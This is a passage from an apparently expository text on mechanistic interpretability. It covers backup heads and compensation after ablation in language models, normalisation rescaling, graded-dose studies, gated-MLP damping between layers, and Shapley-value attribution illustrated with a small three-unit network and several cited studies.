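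Most automatic methods for finding circuits start from the intact run. A method that removes unnecessary connections one by one will remove one input of an OR relation and keep the other, which has then become necessary. The order of the search can affect which input is kept, so repeated searches may produce different circuits. Gradient methods may miss both inputs, since neither matters while the other is present.

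Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the search by corruption, OR if it appears only in the search by restoration, and ADDER if it appears in both. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will appear in only one of them and be mislabeled. In their experiments on language models, OR relations usually joined alternative paths with the same function, while AND relations often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

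Combining the two searches works well for parallel paths that are both active, but it does not find a backup that is silent until the primary fails, an arrangement philosophers of causation call preemption. In the three-unit network, suppose the intact input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0. B is 0 on both, so neither corrupting nor restoring it changes anything. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run brings y all the way back to 1.5. The two tests would therefore identify A but miss B, which becomes active only when A is missing while x is still 1.

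### A search that found no backup

Researchers cannot find a backup for every behaviour. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between animate and inanimate continuations. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" can continue with a thing such as a light. To measure this choice, they subtracted the average logit of about 450 inanimate nouns from that of about 450 animate nouns.

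They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Their method averages gradients at several points between the two prompts, which reduces the problem of saturation. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the difference between the prompts that it restored. Circuits with 85% faithfulness needed 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models.

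To look for a backup, Punzo and colleagues removed the original circuit and repeated the search on what was left. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in all four models. This result alone is not strong evidence against a backup, because the original circuits were large and could have included the backups. But when they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuit's faithfulness was still just 0.016 to 0.056.

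The loss of performance is more informative than the failed search. Corrupting those 20 animacy connections in the full model lowered faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056, whereas no other tested set of 20 lowered it below 0.58. By contrast, removing GPT-2's three Name Movers reduces the logit difference by 5%. Performance would not have collapsed if an effective backup had taken over for the animacy connections.

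The test was also hard for any backup to pass. The 20 connections carried activations from the prompt with the opposite meaning, so a backup would have had to overcome a false signal as well as replace a missing one. One of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Without that information, a backup for a later component lacks the input it needs.

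Punzo and colleagues note that their result does not rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or backups that different prompts or a different measure would reveal. Removing one late component at a time, with a neutral replacement, would more closely match the experiment that exposed the backup Name Movers.

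## Telling recruited backups from released opposition and rescaling

Knowing which components change after an ablation does not explain why the output survives. After the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the eight backup heads supported the correct name more strongly, but 133 other heads also went from opposing it overall to favouring it. Some of this change could be recruitment, in which a component that contributed little before the ablation now contributes more. Some could be release, in which a component that opposed the lost signal now opposes it less. Some could be rescaling, in which no component responds and normalisation enlarges the signals that remain.

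The difference matters when removing a behaviour, because ablating a recruited backup lowers the output further, while ablating a released opponent raises it if the opponent is still suppressing the output. In the three-unit network with A removed, setting B to zero lowers y from 1.125 to 0, and setting C to zero raises it to 1.5.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The divisor in the final normalisation, S, grows with the size of the residual stream. An ablation usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to a new value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derived how the correct token's logit changes when no other component responds:

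change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

The first term enlarges the logit the model already had, and the second enlarges the contribution lost to the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has restored 0.29 without any component responding. The 2% change has this large an effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is far larger than one head's contribution.

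The same factor applies to every token. It widens a gap of 10 logits between two tokens by 0.2, but it cannot return a token to first place after the ablation has moved that token lower.

Ablating a head usually lowers the divisor because the head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, and its replacement often does not. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens that one last-layer head in Pythia-160M supported most. The divisor fell on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token. Only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads, as in Pythia-1B, so it must have caused the rise.

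Experimenters can test for rescaling by repeating the ablation with the final normalisation's divisor held at its value from the unablated run. Any compensation that disappears came from that normalisation. Earlier layers also normalise their inputs, so excluding rescaling throughout the network requires holding those divisors fixed too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that freezing the normalisation in GPT-2 small sharpened the signal from the backup heads, so rescaling is unlikely to be why those heads stand out.

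Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers and several models. They sometimes describe this as a share of the compensation, but the calculation divides by the head's direct contribution. They regard the figure as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement, because of how they selected tokens and limited the percentages.

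### Release of components that opposed the signal

Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the later one's response, so the output falls by only 0.3, although the lost direct contribution was 1. The difference of 0.7 counts as compensation even though no other component has taken over the early component's role.

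Rushing and Nanda call the later component's subtraction "erasure" and the loss of that subtraction "anti-erasure". Removing the early component produces anti-erasure only if that component causes the subtraction. If something else drives both components, the subtraction continues after the early one is removed, and the full loss reaches the output.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head that opposes other components in this way. The head, number 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, suppresses whatever token the model is predicting. In the Mary and John task, the Name Mover Heads raise the logit of "Mary" and this head lowers it. Without the Name Movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head lowers the logit less. It is one of the two heads in the circuit that oppose the right answer.

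Single neurons can also oppose a token less after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues had found that whole MLP layers suppressed the favoured token less after an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda examined individual neurons in such layers. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most. On each token, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct logit and now lowered it less. The layer as a whole often raised that logit strongly, so the layer's total alone would have hidden the neuron's opposition.

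A few neurons can account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer replaced at least 10% of an ablated head's direct contribution in more than 40% of cases. But the responsible neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.

About 40% of the neurons in these layers changed slightly, in both directions, and many of the changes cancelled. Selecting the neurons with the largest gains leaves out the losses, so the selected neurons can appear to restore more than the whole layer does. Released opposition also explains only part of the recovery in MLP layers. In Llama-7B, only the single most responsive neuron typically opposed the correct token before the ablation.

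Identifying released opposition requires evidence that a component's contribution is negative in the intact network, that it is less negative after the ablation, and that removing the signal caused the change. If the contribution becomes positive, the loss of opposition explains only the rise to zero.

### What a switch would look like

A backup might stay off while the main signal is strong enough and turn on when the signal falls below some level. Its response would then be flat above that level and rise as the signal falls below it. Seeing this shape requires measuring the response at several signal strengths, not just after a single ablation.

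In the three-unit network with x = 1, B behaves like such a switch, while C responds in proportion to what it reads. Holding B at zero isolates C's response to A:

| A | B | C with B held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 2 (intact) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Both columns change linearly with A between A = 0 and A = 2, so doses in that range alone cannot separate a switch from a standing response, however many the experimenter tries. Raising A to 3 separates them, because C becomes more negative while B stays at zero.

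Holding B fixed also matters, because a curved response in C may come from another component along the route. If B can respond, C takes the values −0.75, −0.5, −0.4375 and −0.375. Its response now bends at A = 2, even though C itself has no threshold.

### The graded-dose study

Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal in this way in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers used 478 to 598 pairs per model, all of which the model judged correctly. In each model they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They then changed the core's activation and measured how downstream units responded.

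To compare changes across prompts, they expressed each one as a dose. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its natural value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. If the neuron has the value 4 on one statement and 0 on its partner, setting it to 1 on the first statement gives a dose of −0.5.

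Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to measure the dose of mean ablation for two Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other. This could be one reason why compensation varies so much from token to token.

The study proposes that a downstream unit's contribution E to the right verdict follows a straight line:

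E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues fitted one slope for true and false statements together, with a separate intercept for each. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it contributes less to the right verdict when the core's signal is stronger. They call a unit with a positive slope a relay.

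The strongest counterweight in Qwen had an average intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. On the fitted line, it contributes −2.95 logits in the intact model and −1.79 when the core's signal is absent. Removing the signal therefore raises support for the right verdict by 1.16 logits, but the neuron's contribution is still negative. Even at a dose of −1, its fitted contribution is −0.63. The neuron helps only when the core carries a false signal stronger than the one the partner statement would produce, because opposing a wrong signal supports the right answer.

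Of the 81 downstream units tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Most of the units were MLP neurons, but some were parts of attention heads.

#### How far the straight line holds

After fitting the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, the researchers tested two new doses, 0.5 and −0.5. The median prediction error was at most 9% of a unit's range of responses, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence of a smooth response within the tested range, but weaker evidence of an exactly straight one. Joining the neighbouring measurements reduced the squared error to about a quarter of the straight lines' error, and a quadratic curve reduced it to about a sixth, so the responses curve slightly.

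Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines. The researchers did not run the test that separates B from C, which requires a dose above 1 to strengthen the core's signal beyond its natural value.

Averaging could also hide a threshold, because the lines describe means over hundreds of prompts. If a unit switched fully on at a dose that varied between prompts, and these doses were spread evenly over the range, the average would be a straight line. Ruling this out would require looking at responses on single prompts.

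#### Predicting the response from the weights

Ahmad and colleagues also used each model's weights to measure how closely the directions each downstream unit reads align with the direction the core writes, relative to random units in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the unit's slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. A researcher could therefore use the weights to decide which units to test first.

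The weights did not predict whether a unit would be a counterweight or a relay. The alignment measure also does not account for sign or for influence through attention patterns. It tracked a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it tracked the slope, but these are hard to separate because the intact effect, own + γ, includes the slope.

The ratio of 52 to 16 also may not hold for other units, because the researchers picked units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". They picked them before running any doses, so they could not have selected units for fitting the law.

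#### The Name Movers again

The study's second test used GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task, for which other researchers had already chosen the components. Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the three Name Movers together. Ten heads from the known circuit were in later layers and could respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes.

The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Five of the seven backup heads that could respond had reliable slopes, from about −0.02 to −0.13, and the other two had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. For these ten heads, alignment with the Name Movers predicted response size only when the researchers computed alignment using the query weights, which suggests that the Name Movers affect where later heads attend.

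One response was strongly curved, that of the other head that opposes the right answer. This head receives much of the Name Movers' signal through the copy-suppression head. When the researchers fixed the copy-suppression head along with the Name Movers, the curve became nearly straight, so the bend came from an intermediate component, as it did with C in the three-unit network.

This test is limited because its fits depend heavily on the intact run. Without that run, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes. The test also applied its doses by swapping signals between prompts, while the original experiment replaced all three Name Movers with averages.

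### Why 4.5% and 30% can both be right

Rescaling might also change a downstream unit's measured contribution, so Ahmad and colleagues checked how much of the response it could explain. They measured the final divisor in Llama, Gemma and Qwen on 50 pairs per model. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the contribution of each model's featured neuron, and at most 0.6% at a dose of −1. In half of the comparisons, it changed the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling also cannot turn opposition into support, because it multiplies a contribution by a positive number.

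This 4.5% ceiling is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% because the percentages measure different things. Their estimate is the share of a removed head's direct contribution that normalisation restores across the whole logit, while the ceiling is the share of one responding neuron's change that normalisation can explain. Rescaling can have a large effect on the output and a negligible effect on any one component. In the earlier example, a ratio of 1.02 restored 0.29 of a lost 0.5, or 58%, but the same ratio would change a neuron's contribution of −0.5 by only −0.01.

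The studies also used different models and interventions. Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads, mostly in smaller models, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped neuron activations. A swap adds another signal to the stream and does not necessarily shrink it. In Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew on true statements as the dose moved away from 1. Ahmad and colleagues say that their ceiling does not apply to deletions, where the divisor still needs to be held fixed.

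### Standing opposition or dormant backups

Ahmad and colleagues attribute apparent repair to responses already present in the intact network, whereas *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes dormant backups that an ablation activates.

Standing opposition explains why many compensating units worked against the right answer before any ablation, why copy suppression has such a large effect, and why the response depends on how strongly an ablation changes the signal. It also fits the behavior of a head that Rushing and Nanda studied in GPT-2 medium. The more of the head's own output they added back into its input, the more its direct contribution fell, so the response was graded even when they strengthened the signal.

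The backup heads in GPT-2 small are harder to explain as released opponents. Their combined direct contribution was already positive before the knockout and rose after it, which could not happen if they had only stopped opposing the answer. Ablating these heads also tended to have a larger effect after the knockout, whereas ablating a released opponent such as C has a smaller one.

Rushing and Nanda copied the residual stream that the Name Movers read to the place where the backup heads read it, and the backup heads began to copy names. They suggest that both groups respond to a shared cue that a name is needed, which the Name Movers normally remove once they have supplied the name. Without the Name Movers, the cue remains and later heads respond to it. The backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text, so replacing the Name Movers is not their only role. However, copying the stream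 in this way is a drastic intervention, because it has the same effect as deleting every layer in between. The explanation also does not apply to every head, since the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads in Rushing and Nanda's informal observations.

The two accounts sound more different than they are. A negative slope means that a unit contributes less when the core's signal is stronger, but the unit need not oppose the right answer in the intact network. One counterweight in Mistral has an intercept of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 when the core's signal is absent. This unit looks like a silent backup and also follows the proposed law.

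Even the backup in the proof from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which contributes (1 − q)b, would increase its contribution linearly if the primary signal q fell gradually from 1 to 0. A component can therefore be silent in the intact network because another signal fully suppresses it, even if the component has no threshold.

Strengthening the signal would help to tell these cases apart:

| Type of component | Signal strengthened | Intact | Signal removed |
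|---|---|---|---|
| Released opponent | More negative | Negative | Less negative or zero |
| Backup with a switch | Zero | Zero | Positive |
| Backup held back in proportion | Negative | Zero | Positive |

The table assumes that the switch is off at the natural strength, and saturation could flatten any of these responses. The published evidence on the GPT-2 backup heads does not include the strengthened condition. It supports a graded response within the natural range for some of the heads, but does not distinguish a proportional response from a switch that turns on just below the natural value. Ahmad and colleagues say they have not ruled out components that activate only under ablation. Their results make standing responses a good first explanation for compensation in the units they tested, but do not show that all compensation is standing opposition.

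### Adjacent layers that correct each other

Whole layers also oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often write in opposite directions, then varied how much of one layer's output reached the next, from none to twice the natural amount. The next layer's opposition increased nearly linearly with the strength of the output it received. A shared input to both layers could not explain this, because only the earlier layer's output had changed.

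When Patrawala and colleagues removed the output completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. So some of the compensation went beyond the loss of opposition. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that normal text does not produce.

They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last three digits, and the next might keep only "million". To look for this selectivity, they calculated how the next layer would respond to small changes in different directions. Among the directions that made up most of the previous layer's output, some responses clustered near complete cancellation and others near reinforcement by half. Layers that did not oppose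 their predecessor showed neither cluster. But the researchers did not test whether the cancelled directions represented features that did not fit the context.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less selective explanation. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. One passes through a nonlinear function, the gate, and the other does not:

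neuron's output = gate(g) × u × output direction

A gate is closed when g is zero or negative, but the common gate functions do not return exactly zero for negative g. With SiLU, g = −1 gives a gate value of about −0.27, so if u is 2, the neuron writes −0.54 times its output direction. If that direction is similar to the one it reads through u, the neuron subtracts part of what it read.

To measure how much this matters, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed one layer's output from the input of the next MLP. They split what the next layer writes along that output into three terms:

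net writing = attention + co-writing − damping

Co-writing is what the MLP writes in that direction even when the previous output is absent, so it can explain why the next layer may support a missing output. Damping is how much less the MLP writes there because the output is present, so it measures the opposition released when that output is removed. Adjacent layers cancel when damping exceeds the other two terms combined. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the damping was 0.336, so removing one layer's output made the next MLP write back about a third of it.

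In all ten gated models examined, neurons with closed gates and similar input and output directions supplied most or all of the damping. Their share ranged from 71% to 140%, and a share above 100% means that other neurons had the opposite effect. Nine of the models showed some cancellation, but it was weak in four of those nine because attention and co-writing nearly balanced the damping.

In every gated model, the MLP damped the previous layer's output from another token at least as strongly as its output from the current token, so the damping was not specific to the current output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also repeated the earlier whole-layer analysis on the model that Patrawala and colleagues had used. In that model, a layer opposed 34% of its predecessor's output, 35% of the predecessor's output from another token, and 31% of a random direction. The clusters near cancellation and reinforcement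 also appeared for the other token's output, although fewer directions showed reinforcement. The clusters are therefore poor evidence that a layer rejects wrong features, but these averages could still hide selective treatment of particular features.

An intervention on the gates supports this explanation. The researchers continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine between adjacent layers' outputs rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while ordinary continued training left it at −0.170. Llama-3.2-1B responded similarly, though they trained it only once. The cancellation depended on the closed gates in these two models. Removing the negative part also made the models worse at predicting text, by 0.165 and 0.341 nats respectively, and the experiment did not establish whether the cancellation was useful.

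GPT-2 has no gates, but its MLPs also damp the previous layer's output, through active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. Its attention and co-writing outweigh this damping, so neighbouring layers reinforce each other overall. An ablation could therefore still release a response even when layers show no net cancellation.

Release at this level can follow the removal of almost any signal, including one there was no reason to reject. A component that opposes a particular answer should therefore also be tested with an unrelated signal of the same size. If it opposes both equally, its response provides little evidence about the behaviour under study.

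## Dividing credit by removing many components together

One way to rank components is to remove each one on its own and measure how much the output falls. This works if every component adds a fixed amount to the output, but not if components interact. In the three-unit network with x = 1, removing A lowers the output by 0.375, removing B changes nothing, and removing C raises the output by 0.5. The scores of 0.375, 0 and −0.5 add up to −0.125, although the three units together produce 1.5.

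Removing the units in every possible combination gives a fuller picture:

| Intact units | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 1.5 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A and C | 1.5 |
| B and C | 1.125 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 |

How much A contributes depends on which other components are present. Restoring A to an empty network adds 2, restoring it when only B is present adds 0.5, and restoring it when both B and C are present adds 0.375. Removing A alone from the full network measures only the 0.375.

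### The Shapley value

In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. To apply it to a network, let v(S) be the output when only the components in the set S are intact. With n components in total, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where the sum runs over all n! orderings R, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of components that come before i in the ordering. In other words, one starts with everything removed, restores the components one at a time, and notes how much the output changes when i returns. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Three units have six orders:

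| Order of restoration | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B, C, A | 0.375 | 1.5 | −0.375 |
| C, A, B | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0 |
| Average | 1.125 | 0.6875 | −0.3125 |

Each row adds up to 1.5, so the averages do too. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the intact output and the output with everything removed. The rule also gives equal credit to interchangeable components and no credit to a component that never changes the output. If two outputs are added together, each component's credit for the sum is the sum of its credits for the two outputs. No other rule meets all four conditions. They make the division consistent, but the credits may still not measure what a researcher wants to know.

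B receives a credit of 0.6875 even though it is inactive in the intact network. All of this credit comes from the three orders in which B returns before A. A Shapley value therefore describes a contribution averaged over damaged states. B's credit should be 0 if the goal is to explain what produces the output on this input, but that figure would badly mislead someone who wants to abolish the output.

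The value also cannot show that B was recruited. Suppose B were always active at 1.5, and both C and the output used the larger of A and B instead of their sum. All eight outputs, and therefore the Shapley values, would be the same as before, but B would never respond to the loss of A. Telling the two networks apart requires recording B's activity before and after ablating A.

### The cost of testing combinations

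Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis applies Shapley's rule to a network with parts removed. Keinan and colleagues introduced it in 2004, and *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied it to gene knockouts in yeast and to a worm's sensory neurons. The worm data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs of neurons. A regression model predicted the rest and explained 65% to 80% of the variance in held-out combinations.

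Kaufman and colleagues also measured the interaction between two components. They treated the pair as a single component, calculated its Shapley value, and subtracted the Shapley value of each member when the other is missing. For A and B this gives 1.75 − 1.75 − 1.3125 = −1.3125. The negative sign indicates overlapping functions. Conditional co-ablation gave 1.125 for the same pair because it keeps C intact. With C removed, it would give 1.5. The interaction is the average of these two values with the sign reversed.

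The number of combinations doubles with each added component. Three components have 8 combinations, 20 have about a million, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore usually sample random orderings. One ordering of n components takes n + 1 runs and yields one contribution for every component. In the three-unit network, averaging 100 orderings would estimate B's value with a standard error of 0.07, and averaging 1,000 would reduce it to 0.02.

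Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used 1,000 orderings to rank the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, which took just under nine days on one graphics card. Experts are alternative MLPs within a layer, and this model uses two of the eight in each layer for each token. The researchers then tested the arithmetic ranking on school mathematics problems, where the model's accuracy was about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing one high-ranked expert reduced it by a similar amount.

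Approximations can reduce the computation required. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, with a method that considers interactions only between pairs. Any such approximation omits interactions among three or more components. In the three-unit network, for example, the single and pairwise effects measured from the empty network would credit A with 1, B with 0.5625 and C with −0.4375. These add up to 1.125 instead of 1.5.

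Most of the sampled networks are also badly damaged, a problem that more computing power would not solve. In a random ordering, a component is equally likely to take any position, so about half of its contributions are measured in networks that lack at least half of the other components. Removing the top 40 experts from Mixtral reduced its accuracy on the mathematics problems to zero. Many of the sampled networks may therefore be unable to do the task at all, and restoring one expert to them can reveal little. Each removal also needs a replacement value, and many replacements together may take the network far from any natural state.

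Joint removal is most useful when the damaged states are themselves of interest. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), for example, uses Shapley values to decide how strongly to compress each layer of a language model. Compressing one layer changes the input to later layers, which may amplify the error or compensate for it, so the harm from compressing a layer depends on how the others have been compressed.

Diagnosing a circuit takes less compute if it starts with removing a suspected group of components together and comparing the loss with the sum of the losses from removing each component alone. This takes one extra run per group. If the two values differ substantially, a full analysis can follow, which needs only 1,024 combinations for ten candidates.

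### Lesioning a network that plays Space Invaders

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and multiple lesions in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm chose the network's wiring and weights. The network had 51 connections and 19 neurons, including 12 input neurons that received a compressed version of the screen and six output neurons, one for each action. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player.

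The researchers removed each neuron and each connection one at a time and collected 512 scores for each lesion, with each score averaged over 16 games. Testing every combination would have been impractical, so they sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations. They kept the weights fixed throughout.

The most damaging single lesion cut the connection from neuron 0 to itself, yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including this one, did no harm.

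Neuron 0 is the output neuron for doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well removes the excitation that the loop counteracted, so the player still works. Neuroscientists have seen similar paradoxical effects in animals and people, where a second lesion restores a function that the first disrupted.

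Suppose freezing lowers performance by D points and the rest of the network is intact. Removing one connection at a time gives the loop a score of D and the connection from neuron −4 a score of 0. Adding the loop raises performance by D when that connection is present and by 0 when it is absent, so the loop's Shapley value is D/2. Adding the connection changes nothing when the loop is present and lowers performance by D when it is absent, so its value is −D/2. In the sampled values, too, the loop had the highest value of any connection, and the connection from neuron −4 had a large negative value that did not show up in single lesions.

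Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. Their evidence is clear for connections but less so for neurons. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of the neurons, which they attribute to the loop. But lesioning neuron 0 alone did no harm, even though it removes both the loop and the input that the loop restrains. Its high value must therefore come from networks in which other neurons were also missing. Whether single lesions underrated neuron 0 depends on whether those networks matter to the question being asked.

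Single lesions that changed the network's functional connectivity more also tended to lower the score more, which seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking. The Shapley values showed no such relationship to the connectivity changes. However, the connectivity changes and score drops came from the same single lesions, so their agreement could not reveal an effect that appears only when two connections are missing.

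### Activity and causal contribution

B is silent in the intact three-unit network, so its activity there does not indicate its Shapley value. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between activity and contribution in a network of 36 units that predicted a chaotic signal. The connections among the units were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the weights that combined the units' activities into the output. The researchers calculated Shapley values at every time step, so each unit's contribution was a signal over time, and the 36 contributions added up to the output.

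Units' contributions often looked nothing like their recorded activity. Unit 32's activity hardly varied, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, but the unit contributed considerably to the output. Some units' contributions rose and fell with their activity, some moved in the opposite direction, and others showed no clear relationship.

This is partly because the output weights differ. The unit with the largest output weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. Nonlinear functions also make a unit's contribution depend on the other units. If a neuron computes tanh(a + b), an input of a = 1 has a Shapley value of 0.48 when b = 1 and 0.76 when b = −1.

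The researchers retrained the output weights after each perturbation to keep the network stable. They report that retraining did not affect the overall pattern, but the measured contributions therefore combine the immediate effect of removing components with some relearning. In a transformer, direct logit attribution already accounts for the output weights, so it would reveal a component like unit 32, whose small activity has a large direct effect, but not contributions that depend on later nonlinear steps.

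### Repeated layers in a language model

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, found that in a current language model, too, the effects of removing components one at a time can fail to add up to the effect of removing them together. Their model, Accordion, has 6 billion parameters and 24 layers. At its highest setting, layers 7 to 18 each run twice in succession with the same weights, and each adds a second set of outputs to the residual stream.

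They removed the second outputs of chosen layers, left the first pass intact, and let everything downstream respond. On 1,800 documents, they measured how much the prediction loss rose, in thousandths of a nat per token:

| Repetitions removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect as share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
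| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |
| All twelve | 53.30 | 13.38 | 25% |

The effect of removing three adjacent repetitions together was 15% to 33% of the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, compared with 96% to 103% for spaced repetitions. Adding up all twelve single effects would overstate the benefit of the repetitions fourfold.

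A backup would produce the opposite pattern, with a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects, as for A and B in the three-unit network. In Accordion, removing the repetitions of layers 10 to 12 together damaged the predictions less than removing any one of them alone, where the damage ranged from 5.66 to 7.28. Once one of these repetitions is missing, the other two make the predictions worse, much as the excitatory input harmed the Space Invaders player once its loop was removed.

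One possible reason is that a layer's second pass depends on the second pass of the layer before it. Training may have encouraged this, because the model always repeated an unbroken run of layers starting at layer 7 and never trained with a single repetition missing. But it also never trained with only layers 10 to 12 unrepeated, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain why removing all three repetitions did so little damage.

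Distance between layers is not a sufficient explanation either. The adjacent and spaced groups contain different layers, and adjacent pairs varied widely. Removing the repetitions of layers 10 and 11 together had an effect equal to 47% of the sum of their single effects, compared with 97% for layers 9 and 10.

None of these ratios alone proves compensation, because effects can fail to add up even when nothing offsets the loss. Suppose two components each contribute 1 and the output is max(0, sum − 1). Removing either component or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The joint effect is therefore half the sum of the single effects, even though neither component's contribution changes when the other is removed.

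Zhang and colleagues also found that the second outputs of layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 pointed against the first output of the next layer, much like the opposition between neighbouring layers in other models. However, they measured this only in the intact model. They note that identifying compensation would require removing a repetition and measuring how the outputs of later layers change.

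## How compensation varies with model size, training and type of damage

Removing ten attention heads does different amounts of damage in small and large models. In the six Pythia models compared in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, the ten strongest retrieval heads, which fetch the right name from earlier in the sentence, contribute between 1.3 and 3.7 logits to the answer. The size of the loss affects the share that a network can restore, because a component that opposes the answer can restore only as many logits as it was subtracting. Restoring 0.4 logits offsets 80% of a 0.5-logit loss, but only 11% of a 3.7-logit loss.

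Removing the same number of heads from each model can suggest the wrong trend with model size. When Wang removed five induction heads from each of several models, GPT-2 small lost 60.8% of its advantage on repeated text, GPT-2-medium 4.7% and GPT-2-large 3.6%. Wang calls the two larger models the extreme cases of compensation. But GPT-2-large has five times as many heads as GPT-2 small, so its five heads may have contributed a smaller share of its advantage to begin with. A fairer test removes heads until each model has lost the same direct contribution, then compares how much of that loss reaches the output.

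### Four parts of the response

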